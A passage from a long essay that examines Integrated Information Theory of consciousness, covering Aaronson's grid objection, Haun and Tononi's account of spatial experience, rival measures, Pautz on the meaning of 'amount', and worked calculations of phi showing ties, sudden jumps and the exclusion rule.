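Tononi also tried to make the conscious grid plausible. Even someone looking at a blank screen is aware, without effort, of many places on it, of which ones lie to the left of others, and of which are close together. According to IIT, some physical mechanism must specify this structure of her experience through its causes and effects. A grid of units connected to their neighbours does so, whether the units are on or off. Tononi says that such a grid creates space from its own point of view, as well as representing it for an observer.

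Aaronson first thought this passage confused experiencing a wall with the experience a wall might have. He wrote that you can smell a rose, "but that doesn't mean the rose can smell you." Griffith objected that neither Tononi nor Koch had ever suggested such a thing. Aaronson agreed and apologised in case he had implied it. He explained that the silly reading had seemed the obvious one, and that he could not work out what else the passage meant.

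On a more charitable reading, Tononi's claim is about the sheets of connected neurons in the viewer's visual cortex, not about the wall. The argument is then that the experience of space has a certain structure, and whatever underlies that experience must have a matching structure of causes and effects. Sheets of connected neurons have that structure, and so do grids of gates. This shows at most that a grid has something the experience of space requires. Someone could accept every step and still think that a sheet of neurons contributes to experience only as part of a working brain. Concluding that the grid is conscious also requires assuming that the structure is sufficient by itself. IIT makes that assumption because it identifies an experience with such a structure.

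Aaronson also objected that a person who looks at a rope experiences an ordered set of points, with some to the left and some in between. If the richness of seen space counts in favour of a conscious grid, the same reasoning about a seen rope should count in favour of a conscious line of gates. But he estimated that a line has low phi, and he took this to mean that IIT counts it as unconscious.

### A line of eight units

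The developed form of Tononi's argument came five years later. Haun and Tononi (2019), in *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, start with the night sky, where a person can pick out spots of any size in any place. They say that space feels extended because of three relations among spots:

- connection, in which two spots partly overlap and the overlap is itself a spot;
- fusion, in which two partly overlapping spots together make up another spot;
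- inclusion, in which one spot contains another.

Other features of space follow from these. The location of a spot is the set of larger spots that contain it, much as an address places a house in a street and a city. The distance between two spots corresponds to the smallest spot that covers both.

For the physical side, Haun and Tononi take a line of eight on/off units, A to H. Each unit reads its own state strongly and its neighbours' states weakly. The probability that a unit will be on at the next step is

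$$p=\frac{x^5}{0.25+x^5}$$

where $x$ is 1 if the unit is on now, plus 1/4 for each neighbour that is on. A single unit that is on therefore stays on with a probability of 0.8, while a unit that is off with one neighbour on has only a 0.4 per cent chance of turning on. With all eight units off, Haun and Tononi go through the 255 possible groups of units, looking for those with an irreducible cause and effect of their own. They use rules that lie between the 2014 and 2023 versions of the theory.

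Haun and Tononi found 133 such groups, which are the line's distinctions. C and D together specify a cause with a value of 0.052 and an effect with a value of 0.081, and the distinction takes the smaller value. The groups CDE and DEF overlap in DE and together make up CDEF, and both DE and CDEF are also among the 133. So CDE and DEF are connected and fused in the way that spots in the sky are. Of the 133 distinctions, 117 satisfy the conditions for extendedness. When Haun and Tononi scrambled the connections roughly at random, they found 153 distinctions, but none satisfied the conditions.

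The structure also changes in ways that resemble changes in experience. When units C to F are switched on, as if a bright patch had appeared, the relations within the patch become stronger and many others weaker, but the structure as a whole remains spatial. When those four units become slightly more sensitive, as neurons do when a person attends to a place, the relations around them grow stronger. Groups of intermediate size are essential. If only single units had causes and effects, nothing would join them. If only the whole line did, Haun and Tononi say the experience could at most be an undifferentiated lump.

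This argument is much more definite than the one Aaronson attacked. It explains why IIT's supporters care about grids in particular, and the scrambled network shows that an arbitrary set of connections would not be enough. But some of the match is less surprising than it looks, because one would expect overlapping groups of neighbours wherever units interact mainly with their neighbours. Haun and Tononi also admit that attention picks out whole clusters of distinctions at once, so introspection can check the match only coarsely.

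The paper leaves the dispute over the XOR grid open in two further ways. Haun and Tononi did not calculate phi for the line as a whole, because they were studying the quality of experience rather than its quantity, so they do not show that the line is conscious. Their units also differ from XOR gates. If even one input to an XOR gate is unknown, its output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the state of a single gate gives no information about what its neighbours will do next. The smallest spots in an XOR grid would therefore have to consist of several gates.

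Their account largely removes the contrast between the rope and the sheet that Aaronson complained about. Their main example is one-dimensional and has the structure they identify with extended space. For a two-dimensional sheet, they describe a few example groups and argue that the same principles apply with one more dimension. In IIT any complex with a phi above zero has some experience, so a small phi would not make a line unconscious, and Mayeux's ring is a one-dimensional arrangement with an enormous structure Phi. A defender of IIT can therefore reply that the rope, or pieces of it, are conscious too. This reply makes the theory less selective, but it also implies more of the conclusions that Aaronson finds absurd.

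Proponents of IIT usually argue that explaining how the brain locates things does not explain how the space around them feels. *Of maps and grids*, written from the side of IIT, makes this argument about a visual system that turns the eyes towards a bright dot. But a critic can also ask why a grid should feel like anything just because it contains groups of units whose causes and effects overlap. Haun and Tononi answer by assuming that experience is identical to structure, as IIT claims, which is what Aaronson doubts.

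### A rival measure for the same evidence

In *The Problem with Phi*, Cerullo (2015) tested how much IIT's evidence supports it by inventing a competitor, the Circular Coordinated Message Theory, which holds that consciousness is information travelling round feedback loops. The theory's measure, Omicron, is the circulation in the whole system minus the circulation that remains after the system is divided into minimal parts. A photodiode without a loop has an Omicron of zero, and a human brain has a high Omicron because of its many loops between the cortex and the thalamus.

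Cerullo then discusses two of Tononi's cases. The first is split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain. IIT implies that one conscious system becomes two, and so does Cerullo's theory, because each half keeps its own loops. The second is the cerebellum, whose separate modules give information little chance to circulate. Cerullo considers his own theory trivial, so he concludes that evidence supporting it equally well gives IIT little support. He adds a simpler explanation of the cerebellum, which is that it mainly supports and coordinates movement and does not carry out functions such as attention and planning.

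He never gives a formula for circulation, so Omicron has no numerical values. This matters less than it seems, because IIT's classifications of these two cases also come from looking at the wiring. A defender of IIT could fairly object that Omicron is a loose copy of phi, since both depend on loops and both measure what is lost when a system is divided. Even so, the evidence supports only their shared claim that human consciousness needs widespread two-way connections in the brain, not the formula for phi.

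The rival theory would not obviously help Aaronson either, since information also circulates in a grid of XOR gates. A theory that excludes the grid would have to add a condition that IIT does without, for example that an integrated system must also guide behaviour. Such a theory would agree with IIT about split brains and the cerebellum but disagree about the grid.

Cerullo also suggests that Aaronson and Tononi mean different things by consciousness. Aaronson means the consciousness of awake people and animals, which goes with memory, attention and the control of action. Tononi means any experience, including experience without a mind to have it. Cerullo calls the first cognitive and the second noncognitive, and thinks a grid could have the second without the first. He also questions how useful phi would be to a doctor, since a high phi in a patient in a vegetative state would not reveal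 whether she was in pain or had only the sort of experience a grid might have.

Aaronson had jokingly made a similar suggestion, to use separate words for the two things. But Tononi says that a grid's experience of space is the same kind of thing as a person's experience of a blank wall, and if that is true, a new label does not make the grid any less conscious. Still, Cerullo's distinction shows that a theory of bare experience might be little help with the cases people most want it for.

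### More conscious in what respect

The philosopher Adam Pautz thinks strange verdicts should not decide whether to accept IIT. In *What is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness?*, Pautz (2019) says that if a theory fits the evidence from humans and is more elegant than its rivals, perhaps people should accept it despite its odd implications for other systems, as they have accepted odd implications in physics. He objects instead that nobody has explained what IIT means by an amount of consciousness. In an earlier note, *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?*, Pautz (2015) applied this objection to the grid. If the grid's phi is ten times that of a brain, IIT implies that it has ten times as much consciousness as a fully awake person, and Pautz does not know what that means.

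Experiences do vary in degree, but in several ways, and Pautz argues that none of them fits.

| What "amount" might mean | Example | Pautz's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | A rock concert against a barely audible noise | Tononi says that someone looking at a blank wall can be highly conscious |
| Complexity | A Paris street against a smell of mint | The blank wall again, which Pautz takes to be simple |
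| Determinacy | A tomato seen straight ahead against one at the edge of vision | It has a maximum, and phi has none |
| Access | How much of an experience reaches memory and the control of action | It also has a maximum, and a grid has nothing to gain access with |
| Repertoire | How many different experiences a creature could have | It would fall if someone lost her sense of smell, even while she looked at the same white screen |

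Both sides assumed that the amount of consciousness was well defined. Aaronson complained that his matrix system would be billions of times more conscious than a person. That comparison makes sense only if one amount of consciousness can be a multiple of another, and Tononi did not object to it.

Pautz also considers whether "amount" refers to something that people cannot grasp because they always have the same level of it. He rejects this because Tononi and Koch say that a person's level changes with age, drowsiness and drink. If so, people should have some acquaintance with the difference.

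Haun and Tononi's work suggests an answer on the second row of the table. They deny that experiencing a blank canvas is simple, because the experience contains a huge number of spots and relations. Since structure Phi is a total over these, the amount of consciousness could be the amount of structure in an experience. This meaning is definite, but it again gives astronomical numbers, as with Mayeux's ring, and it is hard to say what an experience with ten times as many relations would be like. People could not easily check the claim, because they cannot count the relations in their own experience.

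Pautz doubts more generally that IIT can connect its quantities with familiar features of experience. One tone can sound twice as loud as another, and he sees nothing in the theory that would double. He also noted in 2019 that its supporters had offered only one general principle for linking structures with particular experiences, that similar structures go with similar experiences. A scientist could not use that principle to determine whether an unfamiliar creature was experiencing two shades of red or two smells. The account of space, published later that year, is more specific because it matches particular relations with particular features of what people see, but it covers only one kind of experience.

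The question also affects whether a conscious grid would matter morally. One reader of Aaronson's blog asked whether Tononi would rather see a grid of XOR gates or a living human cerebellum destroyed. Another replied that on Tononi's view the grid would experience only space, and so would feel no pain. This is a reasonable answer, but it implies that a system could be far more conscious than a person without anyone having a reason to protect it.

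### What each side would have to show

Aaronson needs a reason to trust the clear negative cases that does not assume that consciousness requires intelligence. A rival theory could provide one if it explained the evidence from brains as well as IIT does, was about as simple, and excluded the grid. There would then be no reason to accept IIT's strange conclusion that the grid is conscious. In 2019 he listed some conditions that consciousness might require, including intelligent behaviour and being unpredictable to outside observers, but he did not combine them into a theory. A critic who argues from the meaning of "conscious" would also have to show that the word excludes grids by definition, which is difficult if it means only that there is something it is like to be the system.

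Tononi needs evidence that integrated information is sufficient for consciousness, but studies of people are badly suited to providing it, because every human brain that produces a report also has memory, attention and control over a body. If researchers found a highly integrated patch of cortex cut off from all of these, they could not ask it anything, and Pautz observes that the reasons for believing in an experience with no influence on thought or action are at best indirect and weak. As with the feedforward twins, Tononi has to rely on the theory's success in explaining human experience. The most useful success would be a prediction about how much richer one experience is than another, which people could compare with their own judgments and which depended on the formula and not just on the presence of loops. It would also begin to answer Pautz by giving "amount" a meaning that people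 could check.

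## Whether the theory's lines are arbitrary

Someone could let a theory overrule common sense about grids of logic gates and still object that IIT draws its lines in arbitrary places. The objection comes in four versions:

- IIT separates systems that do not differ in any way that matters.
- Its formula rests on choices that the properties of experience do not settle.
- Tiny physical changes make large differences to phi.
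- A slightly more integrated whole can end the consciousness of its parts.

An answer to one of these often does nothing for the others.

### What relabelling changes

Hanson and Walker raise the first objection about their same-size twins. They compare the pattern of on and off units that represents a state to the language in which someone speaks a sentence. On this analogy, the AND/OR pair and its twin perform the same computation in different languages, and phi depends on which language a machine happens to use.

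IIT already ignores changes that are only changes of name. Phi stays the same if we swap the names of two units, or swap the labels "on" and "off" for one unit. The four states A, B, C and D can be matched to the on/off patterns of two units in 24 ways, which fall into groups of eight that differ only in such names. That leaves three encodings that differ physically. The four states can be split into two pairs in three ways, and the encodings differ in which two of these splits are represented by single units.

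| One unit separates | The other separates | Gates | Phi (2014 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B from C, D | A, C from B, D | AND, OR | Positive |
| A, D from B, C | A, C from B, D | A unit that copies itself, OR | Zero |
| A, D from B, C | A, B from C, D | A unit that copies itself, and one that stays on only while the first is off | Zero |

The top row shows Hanson and Walker's original network, and the middle row shows their twin of it. Unlike the twin, the original has a physical unit that separates A and B from C and D.

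This difference shows up as soon as the gates are imperfect. Suppose each gate occasionally gives the wrong output, independently of the other. When the original should move to state A, one error takes it to B or C, and two errors take it to D. In the twin, one error leads to C or D, and two lead to B. When the state-transition diagrams include these error probabilities, they no longer match, so the networks are exactly equivalent only if their gates never fail. Hanson and Walker themselves call the wiring of the two networks in their three-unit pair "radically different".

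So the twins differ in more than name. Hanson and Walker could still make the weaker claim that the difference has nothing to do with experience. They point out that the only input in their examples is the passage of time, so nothing in the environment favours one encoding over another. This is true of their examples but not of every system. In a two-unit register that stores the last two inputs, which they also describe, the first unit has to copy the input and the second has to copy the first. They reply, in effect, that many different wirings of a brain could do the same job.

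They also argue that a single on/off unit cannot detect where its signals come from, so no component could experience integration. This does not count against IIT, which attributes experience to the complex and not to its units. Functionalists likewise do not expect a single neuron to understand the function it serves.

The remaining disagreement is over which kind of equivalence matters, and calling the theory's lines arbitrary adds nothing to it. But the defence of IIT assumes that there is a fact about which things are a network's parts.

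### Choices that the axioms leave open

Albantakis and colleagues say that the 2023 version is the first to use measures that satisfy the theory's requirements uniquely. For one ingredient they have a theorem to cite. Their formula for a system's power over itself is the only one with three properties that they call causality, specificity and intrinsicality. Much of the rest depends on two principles that are not among the five properties of experience:

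- **Maximal existence:** what exists is what exists the most. This selects the system's cause and effect states, the set of units that is conscious, and the scale at which to describe them.
- **Minimal existence:** nothing exists more than the least it exists. This is why the weakest cut counts, and why the smaller of the cause and effect losses does.

The principles of maximal and minimal existence conflict, so someone has to decide when each applies. The photodiode has a phi of 2 ibits only because Albantakis and colleagues use maximal existence to break the tie between its weakest cuts. If they broke the tie with minimal existence, which they already use to choose the cut, phi would be 1. Aaronson doubled the rows of his matrix to avoid the same kind of tie. Ties between sets of units are even more awkward. If several overlapping sets share the highest phi, the theory excludes all of them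 and selects the next best untied set, even though the excluded sets exist more by the theory's own measure.

Ties in the calculation caused more problems in the 2014 version. In a later paper, *On the Non-Uniqueness Problem in Integrated Information Theory*, Hanson and Walker applied that version to the AND/OR pair and obtained 83 different values of phi, depending on how they resolved ties. For many published examples, the possible values included both zero and positive numbers. The 2023 rules resolve ties, which improves the definition, but they do so by stipulation as much as by argument.

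The adjustment for size is another choice. Albantakis and colleagues have a sensible reason for dividing by the number of possible connections that a cut severs. If only a few connections join two large groups of units, the weakest cut should run through those connections and not around a single unit. Aaronson's different divisor addresses the same problem, and the unity of experience gives no reason to prefer either one.

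#### A later change to the formula

Proponents have also changed the formula since 2023. *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* adds a requirement that a system provide itself with alternative states. It measures this with "intrinsic differentiation", and compares the idea to indeterminism. The more certain a system's next state is, the less differentiation it has. In the calculations of He and colleagues, which follow the theory's reference software, phi cannot exceed differentiation.

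Without the ceiling, four parity units that never make an error have a system phi of 4 ibits. With it, the formula that He and colleagues derive gives zero, because the units' next state is fully determined. A photodiode that works perfectly also drops from 2 ibits to zero, so it now counts as unconscious, although it served in 2014 as the simplest example of a conscious system. By the same formula, its phi would be highest, at about 0.75 ibits, if each unit failed to copy the other about 23% of the time.

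Proponents can fairly say that no physical device is perfectly reliable, and that a theory under development should improve. But the earlier formula was also claimed to be the unique translation of the axioms, so a reader has some reason to treat the present one as provisional too.

#### Units and scale

IIT defines a system's parts in a principled way, as the units at whichever scale gives the system the highest phi. Albantakis and colleagues add that a group of smaller parts may serve as a single unit only if it is more integrated than any of its own subsets.

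The restriction prevents anyone from giving a feedforward network a positive phi by describing it differently. If we group rows 0 and 2 of a four-row unrolled network into one large unit and rows 1 and 3 into another, signals run from the first large unit to the second and back, so the network seems to contain a loop. But neither group contains a loop, so each has a phi of zero, which is no higher than that of its subsets, and neither qualifies as a unit.

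For real objects, however, the rule does not yet select anything. Barrett and colleagues point out that at some scales the next state depends on earlier states as well as the current one, and phi then has no definite value. For example, a lamp might repeat a cycle of two dark steps and one bright step but be described only as on or off. If it is off now, it comes on next if it was also off one step ago and stays off otherwise, so "off" alone does not determine the probabilities of the next state.

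In 2019 Barrett and Mediano considered treating all past histories as equally likely. The result does not always settle as the histories get longer, for example when the system is a random walk that drifts without returning to a typical state. If this happens at even one scale, it blocks the search for the best scale, because the search has to compare them all. Voltages are also a problem, because probability cannot be spread evenly over a quantity with no fixed limits. Dividing the voltage into steps avoids this, but nobody has shown that phi stays bounded as the steps get finer.

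These gaps affect some of IIT's results more than others. A feedforward network scores zero because some cut changes no probabilities. Any sensible measure of difference gives that cut a loss of zero, which stays zero whatever the divisor and whichever rule breaks ties. This result depends on allowing one-way cuts but on hardly anything else in the list, whereas the amounts that IIT assigns to looped networks depend on nearly everything in it.

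### Small changes and large jumps

The photodiode also illustrates the third objection. The figures here are unpublished hand calculations using the 2023 formula, without the later ceiling. If both units copy perfectly, system phi is 2 ibits. If one unit makes a mistake once in a thousand steps, its input becomes the single weakest link, breaking the tie, and phi falls to just under 1. If the other unit becomes equally unreliable, the tie returns and phi rises to 1.99. The device with two faulty units therefore has nearly twice the phi of the device with one.

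He and colleagues found the same effect in four parity units that are each right with probability 421/512, or about 0.82. Cutting the three inputs of one unit loses 0.33 ibits, and cutting all twelve connections loses 1.31. Both losses are 0.11 ibits per connection. The theory breaks the tie by choosing the larger loss, which the ceiling reduces to a phi of 1.13. If any one unit becomes even slightly less reliable, cutting its inputs becomes the weakest cut and phi drops to 0.33.

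A defender might dismiss the example because an exact tie between four units is so unlikely, so He and colleagues tested 400 random networks of four units. They took every state with a positive phi and varied the connection strengths along random directions. They found 849 jumps, of which 99 per cent changed phi by between 25 and 100 per cent. In 720 of the jumps, one cut replaced another as the weakest. The weakest cut is the one with the smallest loss per connection, but phi is the total loss, so phi more than triples when a cut of three connections gives way to a cut of ten.

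They also proved that this happens in a network where no two units are equally reliable. When the third unit's reliability reaches about 0.76, a cut of three connections and a cut of ten lose the same amount per connection. Phi is less than 0.273 ibits just below that point and more than 0.870 ibits just above it.

Near one of these jumps, no method of estimating phi is uniformly accurate, however good the data. An experimenter can still establish that phi is at least some value, but the number of trials needed varies enormously. He and colleagues considered 6,000 networks in which phi exceeded half an ibit by at least 0.13 ibits. The one per cent that needed the most trials needed at least 880 times as many as the typical network.

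The best defence of the theory's lines is that the 2023 version measures the amount of consciousness by structure Phi, not by system phi. When one of the four parity units became slightly worse, the full cause-effect structure changed by 0.02 per cent, and the conscious set did not change. An experience would therefore stay almost the same even though system phi fell by more than two thirds.

This reply works for the example but does not cover every case. Exclusion compares the system phi of overlapping sets, so a sudden fall in one set's phi could in principle leave a different set with the highest value. The 129 remaining jumps are also worse than the others, because 128 of them took phi to or from zero. They occurred where the network's selected cause or effect state switched to another. The likely reason is that some cut makes the newly selected state more probable, which the formula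 counts as no loss. A network can therefore stop qualifying as a single conscious system under the theory all at once, without any weakening of its connections.

The theory could avoid some of these jumps by using total loss both to choose the cut and to report phi. Phi would then vary smoothly in the parity networks, and He and colleagues use such a measure for comparison. But it would still jump when the selected states switched, and it would favour cuts around single units, which the adjustment for size is meant to prevent. The jumps are a defect of the present formula and do not show that integration itself is a bad criterion.

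### A larger whole that overrules its parts

Albantakis and colleagues defend exclusion on grounds of consistency. If a set of units counts as one conscious entity because it has the highest phi, the sets that overlap with it should not count, because their phi is lower. But the rule applies however small the difference in phi is. In their three-unit network, the pair A and B has slightly higher phi than the trio. If stronger connections to C put the trio just ahead and left the pair's phi as it was, A and B would stop being a conscious pair, though nothing between them had changed.

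Two photodiodes give a complete example, again calculated by hand with the 2023 formula and no ceiling. Units 1 and 2 copy each other, as do units 3 and 4, and each pair is a complex with a system phi of 2 ibits. If the four units are rewired so that each turns on when an odd number of the other three are on, the four together have a system phi of 4 ibits, and no set of three can have more than 3. Each original pair still has 2, because with the other two units fixed, its members still determine each other's next state.

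If both arrangements start with units 1 and 2 on and units 3 and 4 off, no unit ever changes state in either one. In the rewired network, unit 1 has one other unit on and stays on, while unit 3 has two and stays off. The first pair is exactly as integrated in the second arrangement as in the first. Yet according to IIT, the first arrangement contains two conscious pairs and the second contains one conscious foursome. The result also depends on the tie rule. If ties between cuts were settled by choosing the smaller loss, the foursome would score 1 ibit, the same as each pair.

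The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel applies this objection to groups of people. If the members of a society became so closely connected that its phi exceeded that of a single brain, each member would lose their own consciousness, though their behaviour might hardly change. He concludes that exclusion would make consciousness nearly irrelevant to what people do.

On any plausible reading of the theory, no two people are close to becoming one subject. Speech and writing carry very little information compared with what passes within a brain, so a cut between two people would make almost no difference. Two people could still merge in principle, for example if surgeons joined their brains with more and more artificial fibres. IIT implies that at some point adding a single fibre would turn two subjects into one.

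That sudden change is less peculiar to IIT than it looks. The number of subjects is a whole number, so either it changes at some point or at some stage no definite number is correct. Cutting the fibres between the halves of a brain raises the same question in reverse for every theory on which the operation produces two subjects.

IIT is distinctive in making a system's consciousness depend on whether something larger has a higher score. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch argued in 2019 that this contradicts the theory's own first requirement, that an experience exists for itself. Barrett and colleagues reply that the requirement only makes experience independent of any outside observer's point of view, so outside matter can still affect whether an experience occurs. This removes the contradiction, but in the example of the two photodiodes, the outside units affect the pair only in a loose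 sense. They do not alter its activity or its integration, and they end its experience simply by belonging to a set with a higher score.

Dropping the exclusion rule would also create a problem. In the three-unit network, A alone, the pair and the trio all have positive phi, so without exclusion there would be three overlapping subjects. A person's head would contain one subject for the whole complex, another for the complex without a particular neuron, and so on for billions of neurons. Exclusion gives each person one mind, and taking the maximum is about the least arbitrary way to choose which. The weakness is that the value of phi still depends on contested choices.

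### Zero as a boundary

Defenders of IIT can say that its main line, at a phi of zero, is at least a natural one. If the theory instead had consciousness begin at a phi of 0.3, they would have to explain why it did not begin at 0.31. Zero needs no such explanation, because at zero the whole does nothing beyond what its parts do.

A loop with one weak link is a good test. Unit B copies unit A exactly, and A copies B with probability (1 + e)/2. When e is 1, both links are perfect. When e is 0, A is a fair coin that ignores B, so the pair is feedforward. For anything in between, the weakest cut severs the link from B to A. The probability of the selected effect state is (1 + e)/2 before the cut and 1/2 after it, so by the 2023 formula

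$$\varphi_s=\frac{1+e}{2}\,\log_2(1+e)$$

The cause side gives the same value, also by hand calculation. System phi is 0.076 ibits for e = 0.1, 0.007 for e = 0.01, and about 0.72e when e is very small. Neither unit has a positive phi alone, so the pair is a complex for every e above zero. Whether it is conscious changes abruptly at e = 0, but system phi approaches zero gradually as e does. Structure Phi does too, because A's cause and B's effect both depend on the weak link, and a distinction's value is the smaller of its cause and effect values.

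If every loop behaved like this, worries about a sharp boundary would be much weaker, because an unconscious pair and its nearest conscious neighbour would differ by a vanishingly small amount of experience.

The result fails with one more unit. Let B copy A exactly, let C copy B exactly, and let A copy C with probability (1 + e)/2. System phi is the same as before, so it still fades to zero as e does. The three units form a complex, because every smaller set lacks a loop. But B's cause is A and its effect is C, and neither connection is weak, so B specifies a distinction worth a full ibit. At e = 0 there is no complex and no consciousness, while for any larger e, structure Phi is at least 1 ibit. In a ring of a thousand units with one weak link, 998 units contribute an ibit each, so the quantity of consciousness jumps from zero to at least 998 ibits as soon as e exceeds 0.

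The 2014 version should not have this problem, because it used a single number both to test for consciousness and to measure its amount. Proponents of the 2023 version cannot both use structure Phi to explain why a jump in system phi is harmless and use system phi to explain why the boundary at zero is gradual.

The boundary also matters for hardware. Neighbouring wires leak a little current into each other, so a physical feedforward network probably has some slight backward influence, and its phi may not be exactly zero. With leaks everywhere, many faint loops would be candidates for the complex, and nobody has worked out which would qualify. The proof that a feedforward network has no experience applies to an ideal network, so a real one would need a further argument that its faint loops produce no experience.

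Barrett and colleagues accept a reading of IIT in which a boundary of this kind hardly exists, because the theory divides all of space and time into non-overlapping conscious patches with no gaps, most of them tiny. They suggest that people who dislike this could call the tiny patches "proto-conscious" and reserve "conscious" for structures above a certain level of complexity. That may be a useful way to talk, but it gives up the advantage of drawing the line at zero, since someone would have to choose the level and justify it.

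### Where other theories draw the line

The lines that rival theories draw are not clearly less arbitrary. Workspace theory needs a threshold for how many other processes must have access to a piece of information before it is conscious. Recurrent processing theory needs a minimum amount of feedback, or else a loop of two neurons counts as conscious. A theory that ties experience to metabolism faces borderline cases such as viruses and dormant seeds.

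Hanson and Walker offered group complexity as an example of a measure that ignores encodings. It takes only whole-number values. A counter that cycles through eight states has a group complexity of 1. If the eighth coin left it stuck in the last state instead of returning it to the start, the value would be 0. Group complexity avoids the objection about relabelling, but changing one of the counter's eight transitions is enough to move it a whole step.

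Functionalists can instead accept that some systems may be neither clearly conscious nor clearly unconscious, just as no exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest. But many people find it hard to make sense of a state that is neither an experience nor the absence of one. IIT avoids borderline cases by making the presence of experience all or nothing.

Proponents of IIT could also make their own boundary less sharp by capping the amount of consciousness at system phi. The ring with one weak link would then have almost no consciousness, and Mayeux's ring of parity gates would have less than 8 ibits at any size. But the theory would explain much less about the richness of experience. The dense and sparse coin counters would each have at most 2 ibits of consciousness, although their structure Phi differs nearly sixfold.
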